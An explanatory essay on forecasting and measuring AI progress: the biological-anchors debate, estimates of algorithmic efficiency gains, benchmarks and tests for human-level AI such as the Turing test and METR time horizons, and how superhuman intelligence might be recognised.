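Cotra used wide ranges for each quantity and treated short, medium and long horizons as separate "anchors". She added others based more directly on biology. A person learns what they know in a few decades, so if a model learned as efficiently, its training would take about 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to thirty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At the other extreme, developers might need as much computation as evolution used to produce human brains. She put this at around 10⁴¹ operations, nearly all of them in the nervous systems of nematode worms, which are extremely numerous. Another anchor based the model's size on the size of the human genome.

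She gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and left 10 per cent for the possibility that they were all far too low. She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Finally, she projected the price of computation and a project's spending on it, and compared the amount of computation the project could afford each year with the amount it would need.

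Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. When Cotra wrote, the most advanced model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken and that more careful estimates of the brain's computing power wouldn't help. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be clearly graphed. The brain is evidence of how much computation evolution used for one design, but AI developers will use different methods and could need much more or much less.

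Yudkowsky compares the argument from operations with one about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy in different ways. He thinks the argument from operations only seems better because we know less about how brains use computation.

The analogy is a strong argument against treating parity as the moment when AI arrives, but a less convincing reason to ignore operations altogether. Engineers can usually buy more watts, whereas for decades researchers lacked the computation to train large models, and models have improved fairly predictably as developers have added more.

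He also tested Cotra's assumption that the computation needed halves every two to three years against past progress in AI. If the assumption held, the methods of 2006 should have been enough to match any AI achievement of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. The assumption also implies that networks designed before 2017 should have matched the language model GPT-2 with only about twice its training compute.

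Later work on language models supports him here. In 2017 and 2018 developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, on which current language models are based. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this made a huge difference, and the Transformer's savings in computing power grow as models get larger. No fixed multiple of computing power can therefore make up for not knowing such a method.

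### The bounding reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism was aimed at a claim Cotra hadn't made. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021), he reads her calculation as a soft upper bound. If developers can afford one very wasteful way of training a transformative model, they will probably use either that or a cheaper way found in the meantime. Cotra's report makes the same argument. She expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when datasets or testing might still hold projects back, and to underestimate it over several decades, when people would have time to find another route.

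Yudkowsky doubted even the upper bound, since it assumes that the wasteful method works at all. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of the brain, would stop improving at roughly the level expected of a GPT-4. Nobody has run exactly that experiment, because developers have changed their methods along the way. Alexander (2026) finds in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that no change as drastic as Yudkowsky expected had occurred by February 2026, and that progress had been mostly smooth and measurable. The largest departure he sees is the faster growth that began around 2024, when models started to use more computation for reasoning before they answered.

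The two also disagree about the track record of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cites Charles Platt's half-serious law that AI is always thirty years away, which fits a 2020 report with a median around 2050 suspiciously well. Karnofsky replies that "a few decades" was a good answer for most of the time people were giving it. He also defends Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, which he considers impressive compared with the common view at the time that such AI was nowhere close.

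If Cotra's result is read as an upper bound, it can't be criticized for being twenty years too late. But this reading makes the method less useful for predicting a date, because an upper bound of 2052 is compatible with 2030.

### The number that was wrong

In the retrospective, Alexander attributes most of the error to one number, the rate at which algorithms improve. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and of a related 2023 model by Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. Over ten years, the expected rate reduces the computation needed 14-fold and the actual rate about 59,000-fold.

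The forecast date depends on how fast algorithms improve, as a simplified version of the forecast shows. Suppose a model needs 10¹² times the effective computation available today, and the computation used for training grows 3.6-fold a year, as it did in Epoch AI's data. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 18 years. If they improve threefold a year, it takes less than 12. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

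Cotra based her rate mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured how much computation it took to train an image-recognition network to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times fewer operations, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. Cotra used a lower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities of a transformative model. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Her adjustment made the error worse, but most of the gap between 1.3 and 3 was already present in Hernandez and Brown's figure. Alexander explains that AlexNet's task had become easy, while work at the frontier still had much more room to improve.

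The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. This may have been partly luck, given how uncertain the anchors were.

### How fast algorithms improve

To measure algorithmic progress over several years, researchers need a scale that covers both weak and strong models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They placed each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases.

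They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Models in one family, such as the first generation of Meta's Llama, use the same training recipe but different amounts of compute, so comparing them gives k. The average over three Llama generations was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

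e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better algorithms account for a little over half of the improvement and additional compute for the rest. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for more, perhaps 60 or 80 per cent.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The second Llama generation alone gives a factor of 4, the third gives 20, and the full range is from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The formula also assumes that a new algorithm helps small and large models equally, but the Transformer did not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a technique saves a tenth of the compute on a small training run and three-quarters on a run 100,000 times larger. If developers benefit from such a technique only because they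 have bigger computers, it isn't clear whether to credit the algorithm or the hardware.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in the training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption (2020) | A transformative model | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI's data, as Alexander reports them | Frontier models | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |

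*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, while training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold, based on how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. According to a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, that result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Matching an inefficient model with less compute is real progress, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the most advanced models are improving.

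Evidence from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, also suggests that algorithms play a large role. Kaplan, its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that they have dominated the recent growth in capabilities there. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting all stages of training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). However, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

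Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Studies like that of Ho and colleagues have to rely on such estimates. If the newest models used less compute than outsiders believed, their algorithms must have been better than these studies suggest.

A run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 also achieves far more than the same run would have in 2020. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they become 729 times as efficient over six years, so the run is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods. The equivalent is 5 × 10³⁰ at sixfold a year, but only 5 × 10²⁶ at Cotra's 1.3-fold. The two higher figures fall between the requirements for horizons of one second and one hour in the simplified calculation above. This roughly fits Alexander's description of models in February 2026 as past tasks that take people seconds and working their way through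 those that take hours. The match is loose because a training horizon isn't the same as the length of a task, but it suggests that Cotra's date was further off than her anchors.

### What parity can still tell a forecaster

Moravec's 1988 forecast is the clearest test of whether hardware parity with the brain predicts when human-level AI will arrive. He estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it around 2010. By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer was already 26 times faster than that, but human-level AI had not arrived by then or by 2010. Later estimates of the brain's speed give different delays. Measured to early 2026, when models were working through tasks that take hours, the delay is 18 years from the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight years from the first to reach 10¹⁷, and about four years from the first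 single chip to reach 10¹⁵. With so many possible starting points, nobody could have used parity to predict the year.

Moravec wanted a $1,000 machine because it could compete with a human worker. Cheap hardware did turn out to be more informative than the fastest supercomputer, but the reason was that it makes long training runs affordable. At late-2025 prices, enough chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would cost about $66 million if they ran at peak speed, or $165 million at 40 per cent of it, an amount many companies can raise.

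Parity isn't a strict minimum either. Yudkowsky argues that a mind could run on fewer operations than the brain uses, because a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do a billion sequential steps in that time. A fast serial machine can run a thousand slow parallel steps one at a time, but a slow parallel machine often can't get through a long chain of steps as quickly as a serial one. If he is right, human-level AI could have come before parity, and a forecaster in the 1990s couldn't safely have ruled it out on hardware grounds.

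Once computers match the brain's processing power, a forecaster can no longer predict failure on the grounds that they are too slow to run a mind. Vinge used the threshold in roughly this way, and Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to training. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, supercomputers became fast enough to run a mind in 2008. Too little computation for training remained an obstacle for longer, but it shrank as computation became cheaper and algorithms needed less of it. Someone who still expects machines to fall short of people has to name another obstacle, such as missing data or methods, or defend one of the very high estimates of the brain's processing power.

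## Testing whether an AI has reached human level

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. AGI roughly means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A few weeks later, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, described giving the same model some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The model scored 65 per cent by the standards they apply to human staff. Both judgments can be honest because testers have to decide much of what "human level" means.

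### What the tester has to decide

The most obvious decision is which people to compare the AI with. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 adults can program, and an AI programs better than the other 970 but worse than all 30. It outperforms 97 per cent of the adults but none of the programmers. Comparison groups in real tests differ almost as much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses paid skilled professionals with about five years of experience, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

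Testers have to decide which people to compare an AI with before they collect the data. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) draws on an earlier test of 189 residents of the United States and Britain aged 19 to 78. The data contain nothing about the individuals, so nobody can pick out the graduates and compare an AI with them alone.

The range of tasks matters just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so a tester who considered only mathematics would have rated it much higher than Epoch AI did.

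Another question is how dependable the AI has to be. A score of 95 per cent is very good in an exam, but a payroll clerk with the same success rate would get 50 people's pay wrong every month at a company with 1,000 employees.

Limits on time and cost can also change the result. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. If a tester stopped every task after an hour, the older model would probably lose many of its points. Some tests count steps as well as successes, so an AI that solved puzzles by trying thousands of moves would not match people who needed far fewer. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, according to the test's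 organisers, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. They consider that equal to human performance on this test.

Finally, the tester has to decide whether physical work counts. A language model without a robot body can't plaster a wall, so it fails any test that includes building work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) leaves physical work out and sets the threshold at matching most human experts on most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concedes that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

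### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that doesn't require a list of tasks. Judges interview people and computers by text, and both try to convince the judges that they are human. If the judges can't reliably tell which are computers, the computers have shown human-level intelligence. Turing adapted the idea from a parlour game in which judges guess whether a hidden contestant is a man or a woman.

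Turing left most details of his test open, including how skilled the judges should be. But he predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions.

Kurzweil needed stricter terms for the Turing test because he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass it by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out these terms. A committee of three picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, for a total of 24 hours, and a full session repeats this at least three times. Everyone may invent a life story. The people must have no help from machines and no implants or genetic enhancements.

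The computer then has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human. The judges also rank all four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils. If all three judges decide that the computer is human but also rank it as the least human of the four, it meets the first condition but fails the second, because its median rank is 1. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on the website Metaculus whether an AI will pass on these terms before 2030. They gave it an 85 per cent chance.

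The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much shorter version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then picked which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the AI half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

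GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When it didn't have those instructions, judges picked it as the human only 36 per cent of the time, well short of an even chance. The judges were therefore right in 64 per cent of cases, which is still within the 70 per cent Turing predicted. So whether the model passes depends on its instructions and the pass mark, and neither version has been tested in two-hour interviews.

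The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score by changing how it spoke, without improving its reasoning. The test also penalizes abilities that exceed a human's. A machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly or wrote equally well in forty languages would reveal that it wasn't human unless it hid those abilities. Two-hour interviews with capable judges would leave more time to probe what a candidate understands, but they would still reward a machine for hiding its strengths.

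### Ranking AI among skilled adults

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. It ranks systems by the percentage of skilled adults they match or beat, and separately by whether they are narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the levels. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. An "emerging" level, roughly that of an unskilled person, sits below these, and a "superhuman" level sits above them.

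Because the scale separates performance from breadth, it can rate Deep Blue as a virtuoso at chess without calling it generally intelligent. Language models of 2023 were rated competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only emerging as general systems. The researchers judged that no system had yet become a competent AGI. They left physical work out of the definition.

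Comparing an AI with "skilled adults" stops it from scoring well just by beating 970 people who can't program. It also makes the scale expensive to use, because someone has to find and test skilled people for every task. The higher levels need large samples. Among 100 skilled translators, only one is in the top 1 per cent, so whether an AI reached the virtuoso level would depend on how well that person happened to do on the day. Percentiles are also a poor measure of the size of a difference. A slight improvement could take an AI from the 50th percentile to the 90th in a task that skilled people all do about equally well, but the same step might take years in a task where they differ widely.

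### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as versatile as a well-educated adult and at least as good at each kind of thinking. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups dozens of narrow skills into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, with general intelligence at the top. Psychologists have measured human intelligence for over a century, and most modern tests follow this theory.

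Hendrycks and his colleagues chose ten abilities and gave each a weight of 10 per cent, for a total AGI score between 0 and 100 per cent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, which an employee needs in order to learn on the job. The scores predate all 2026 models.

Fixing the list in advance is an advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for breadth because a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient few of the ten abilities. The paper also finds that the definition doesn't settle whether performing well when given instructions is enough. This matters for a model like GPT-4.5, whose Turing test score depended heavily on its instructions.

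An average can hide a serious weakness, since strength in one ability makes up for failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and compares models under a family of averages:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, and p determines how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and lower values of p punish weaknesses more. Take an invented system that scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 10 per cent on the tenth:

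- The ordinary average (p = 1) is 91 per cent.
- The geometric mean (p approaching 0) is 79 per cent.
- The harmonic mean (p = −1) is 53 per cent.

A tester who required 75 per cent would pass this system under two of the rules and fail it under the third. GPT-5 is an extreme case because its missing memory scores zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. Zero seems too low for a system that many people already found useful at work, but 57 per cent is arguably too high for one that could not retain anything it learned.

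A score of 100 per cent would show that an AI has the abilities of a well-educated adult when each ability is tested separately. Real work usually combines these abilities over hours or days, and METR's method comes closer to measuring that.

### The length of task an AI can complete

METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, called the AI's 50 per cent time horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster.

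To time the tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The AI attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

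where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b describes how quickly the AI's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The curve also shows how much shorter tasks must be for an AI to complete them more reliably. Suppose b is 1, so that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, and the horizon is a 40-hour working week, where the odds are 1 to 1. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which the AI has only on tasks of 10 hours or less. A 99 per cent chance means odds of 99 to 1, which limits tasks to about 24 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers the 80 per cent horizon the more useful guide to how much work people can hand over without checking it. METR publishes that figure too, but not one for 99 per cent, because measuring that would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could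 distort the result.

A 50 per cent horizon describes average success across tasks, so a model's chance of solving any particular task may be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon |
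|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in 2020 that transformative AI would arrive around 2052. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. By March she already thought this much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the models were solving nearly everything in the test, leaving few long tasks to tell them apart.

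*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. The horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). However, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. This was already a problem in January, when METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. Few professionals are available to spend a week or a month on a task to be timed.

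A longer horizon may also not mean a proportional gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid early growth in horizons may have come from models passing through this range.

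Human level has no obvious place on this scale because people can work on one project for years, so a tester has to choose what length counts. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, going from a week to a working year of 50 weeks takes about 5.6 doublings, or 20 months. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. Its tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people it times are also new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, and would be faster if they knew it.

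### Work that a computer can't mark

The November update included some tasks that need human judges. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how quickly the models are improving.

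A likely reason for the gap is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that succeed, works best when a computer can check the answers. This is easy in mathematics and programming but much harder for a choice of research topic, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

Epoch AI found a similar gap with its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tried, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it sets for employees. An average score like the 65 per cent in October doesn't mean that a model can do two-thirds of a job, because a chart that meets two-thirds of the requirements may have the wrong numbers on it, and someone still has to find and correct the errors. But a model that isn't good enough to hire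 is still valuable if it saves an employee half a day.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam estimated the gap between test tasks and real ones in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At 80 per cent success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for comparable models gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

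The size of this gap depends partly on which people the AI is compared with. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes newcomers, and an employee who knows the code may fix in ten minutes what takes a newcomer most of a day. The same task would then count as ten minutes long inside the company and several hours long at METR, even though the AI did equally well in both places. This difference can't easily explain Naam's other finding, that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If he is right, AI is improving more slowly at real research work than at the tasks in METR's test.

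### Easy questions, answered every time

In all these cases, AI falls short at work that is also hard for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in the foreground without steam. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

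Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored their answers in several ways. Besides the usual measure, a model's score on a single try, they checked whether it could find the answer at least once in several tries, and whether it was right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The table shows how the five best models would do if a tester required 95 per cent for human level, a pass mark chosen here only as an example.

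| Rule | Scores of the five best models | Verdict at 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once in several tries | 100 per cent | all pass |
| Right on a single try | 96 to 98 per cent | all pass |
| Right every time, on every variant | 80.5 to 92.4 per cent, 85.8 on average | all fail |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the five models, scored 92.4 per cent on consistency, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026). If the tester lowered the pass mark to 90 per cent, GPT-6.2 Astra would reach human level by all three rules, but the weakest model would still fail on consistency.

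The models are the same in every row of the table. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, it gets four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89 per cent of the time. People make careless mistakes too, and someone who is right 99 per cent of the time would get four in a row right about 96 per cent of the time. A fair tester therefore has to apply the consistency rule to people too before concluding that a model is below them.

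The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on everyday questions. An original question qualified only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam leaves out easy questions that those models always got right. The results are therefore good evidence that AI still fails at some simple things, but a poor estimate of how often it fails at simple things in general.

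Errors in visual perception account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helps much less with pictures than with text. The models would therefore score considerably higher on the same exam if the tester counted only written work.

### Whether uneven abilities can have one threshold

The same models that miscount coffee mugs can solve research problems in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues call this unevenness the jagged frontier. Mollick concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He adds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

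AI passes people at different times in different fields, as it did in chess and Go, which is a good reason to doubt that "human level" is a single point. In between, AI is above human level in some fields and below it in others. By the time it catches up at its weakest ability, it will be far ahead at most of the others, so there will probably never be a machine that equals a person at everything without being better at anything.

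One way to test whether an AI has reached human level is to require it to match people at every task on a list. The AI reaches human level on the day it passes the last task. This test is precise, but the date depends entirely on the AI's weakest ability, so adding one obscure task to the list could delay the date by years.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how long the whole process might take. It expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and it found similar rates of growth in the different fields it compared. If the best field is a thousand times ahead of the worst and every horizon doubles each 3.6 months, the worst needs

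log₂ 1,000 × 3.6 ≈ 36 months

to reach the level of the best. On these assumptions, AI would reach human level over about three years, which is a short enough period to be useful in a forecast. The estimate fails if work that needs judgment is improving more slowly, as Naam's data suggest, because the gap would then keep growing.

Another approach is to count only paid work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. An error such as miscounting mugs then matters only to the extent that it costs someone money. But the value of work changes as AI gets better at it. Once machines can translate documents for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of what people pay for, and the tasks that remain expensive are the ones AI still can't do. AI could therefore improve for years without outperforming people at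 most of the work that is valuable at the time. A fixed list of tasks, such as all the jobs people did for pay in 2020, would prevent this, but it would include plumbing and nursing, which an AI can't do without a body.

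## Recognising intelligence above the human level

Tests that people write and mark can show that a machine has matched human ability, but usually not how far it exceeds it. Suppose 100 mathematicians each contribute one question that they know how to answer. A machine that gets all 100 right has probably outdone every one of them, because none of them could answer all the others' questions. But a far better machine would also score 100, so their scores wouldn't show which was better.

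Marking also makes it hard to recognise intelligence above the human level. If the official answers to two questions on a 100-question test are wrong, a machine that answers every question correctly scores 98, while a person who makes the same mistakes as the examiners can score 100. Many kinds of work, such as business plans and philosophical arguments, have no official answer at all, so the examiner has to recognise an answer better than any they could have written. People can do this up to a point, as editors do when they pick out novels they couldn't have written, but it presumably gets harder as the gap between the examiner's ability and the machine's widens.

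IQ tests are also limited because they rank people against other people. On the usual scale, about one person in 30,000 scores 160 or more. Only one in 76 billion would score 200 or more. That is over nine times the number of people alive, so no sample could be large enough to calibrate such a score.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two ways for a mind to be superhuman. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. One day for the masters is about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Strong superhumanity is a mind that is better in kind, which he admits is hard to describe. He asks instead whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. The dog presumably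 still wouldn't understand algebra after those thousand years, which would take less than nine hours at a million times normal speed.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do but much faster. This is the same as weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

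Speed is the easiest of these to demonstrate, because an observer only has to time the work. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents finished the job in 11 days, when people had expected it to take years. They proved 30,300 theorems in doing so. Anthropic's staff occasionally commented on priorities, but the company says they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal.

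The result is good evidence of speed, but the agents did nothing that people couldn't have done with more time, since Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. The result is weaker evidence of collective intelligence, because a single agent might have done as well if it had run for as long as the whole team combined. Testers could check this by giving one agent the team's entire computing budget.

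Quality is much harder to demonstrate. Strictly, someone would have to show that no number of people could do the same thing in any amount of time, which no experiment could run long enough to establish. A more practical test is whether people can understand the solution once they have it. A student can learn in a term what took mathematicians a century to discover. If specialists studied a machine's proof for decades, checked every step and still couldn't explain why it worked, that would be a sign of strong superhumanity, though not a conclusive one, because the proof might just be convoluted.

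### What observers would see

People might fail to recognise a singularity even while it was happening. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) makes this argument about a society of software minds living in a simulated world on ever-faster computers. He compares what people outside would see with what the inhabitants would experience.

At first, people outside the society could record events and replay them in slow motion. If the society ran a thousand times faster than they did, one of its days would take nearly three years to watch, so they would fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only crude physical quantities. The inhabitants' messages might also become unreadable, because compressing a message to save memory removes every regularity and makes it look like random noise. Hutter doubts that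 the people outside would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

The inhabitants might not notice anything either. If their minds and their surroundings speed up equally, life feels the same as before, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power is used to create more inhabitants instead, each is only as intelligent as before. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

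So computers could speed up enormously without anyone observing an explosion of intelligence. Whether an unobserved explosion would have happened depends partly on whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence. Chalmers stipulates that it doesn't, but Hutter finds the two hard to separate. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it seems odd to call the faster one more intelligent. But a mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't has more time to think between observations, and should make better decisions. Extra time probably helps only up to a point. A chess player given ten times as long for each move usually plays better, but a doctor who spends ten times as long on the same thermometer reading soon learns nothing more from it.

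Intelligence may also have a maximum. Children can learn a perfect strategy for noughts and crosses, and nobody can play more intelligently than that, however fast they think. Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to search every line of play to the end, but this takes far too much computation. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it.

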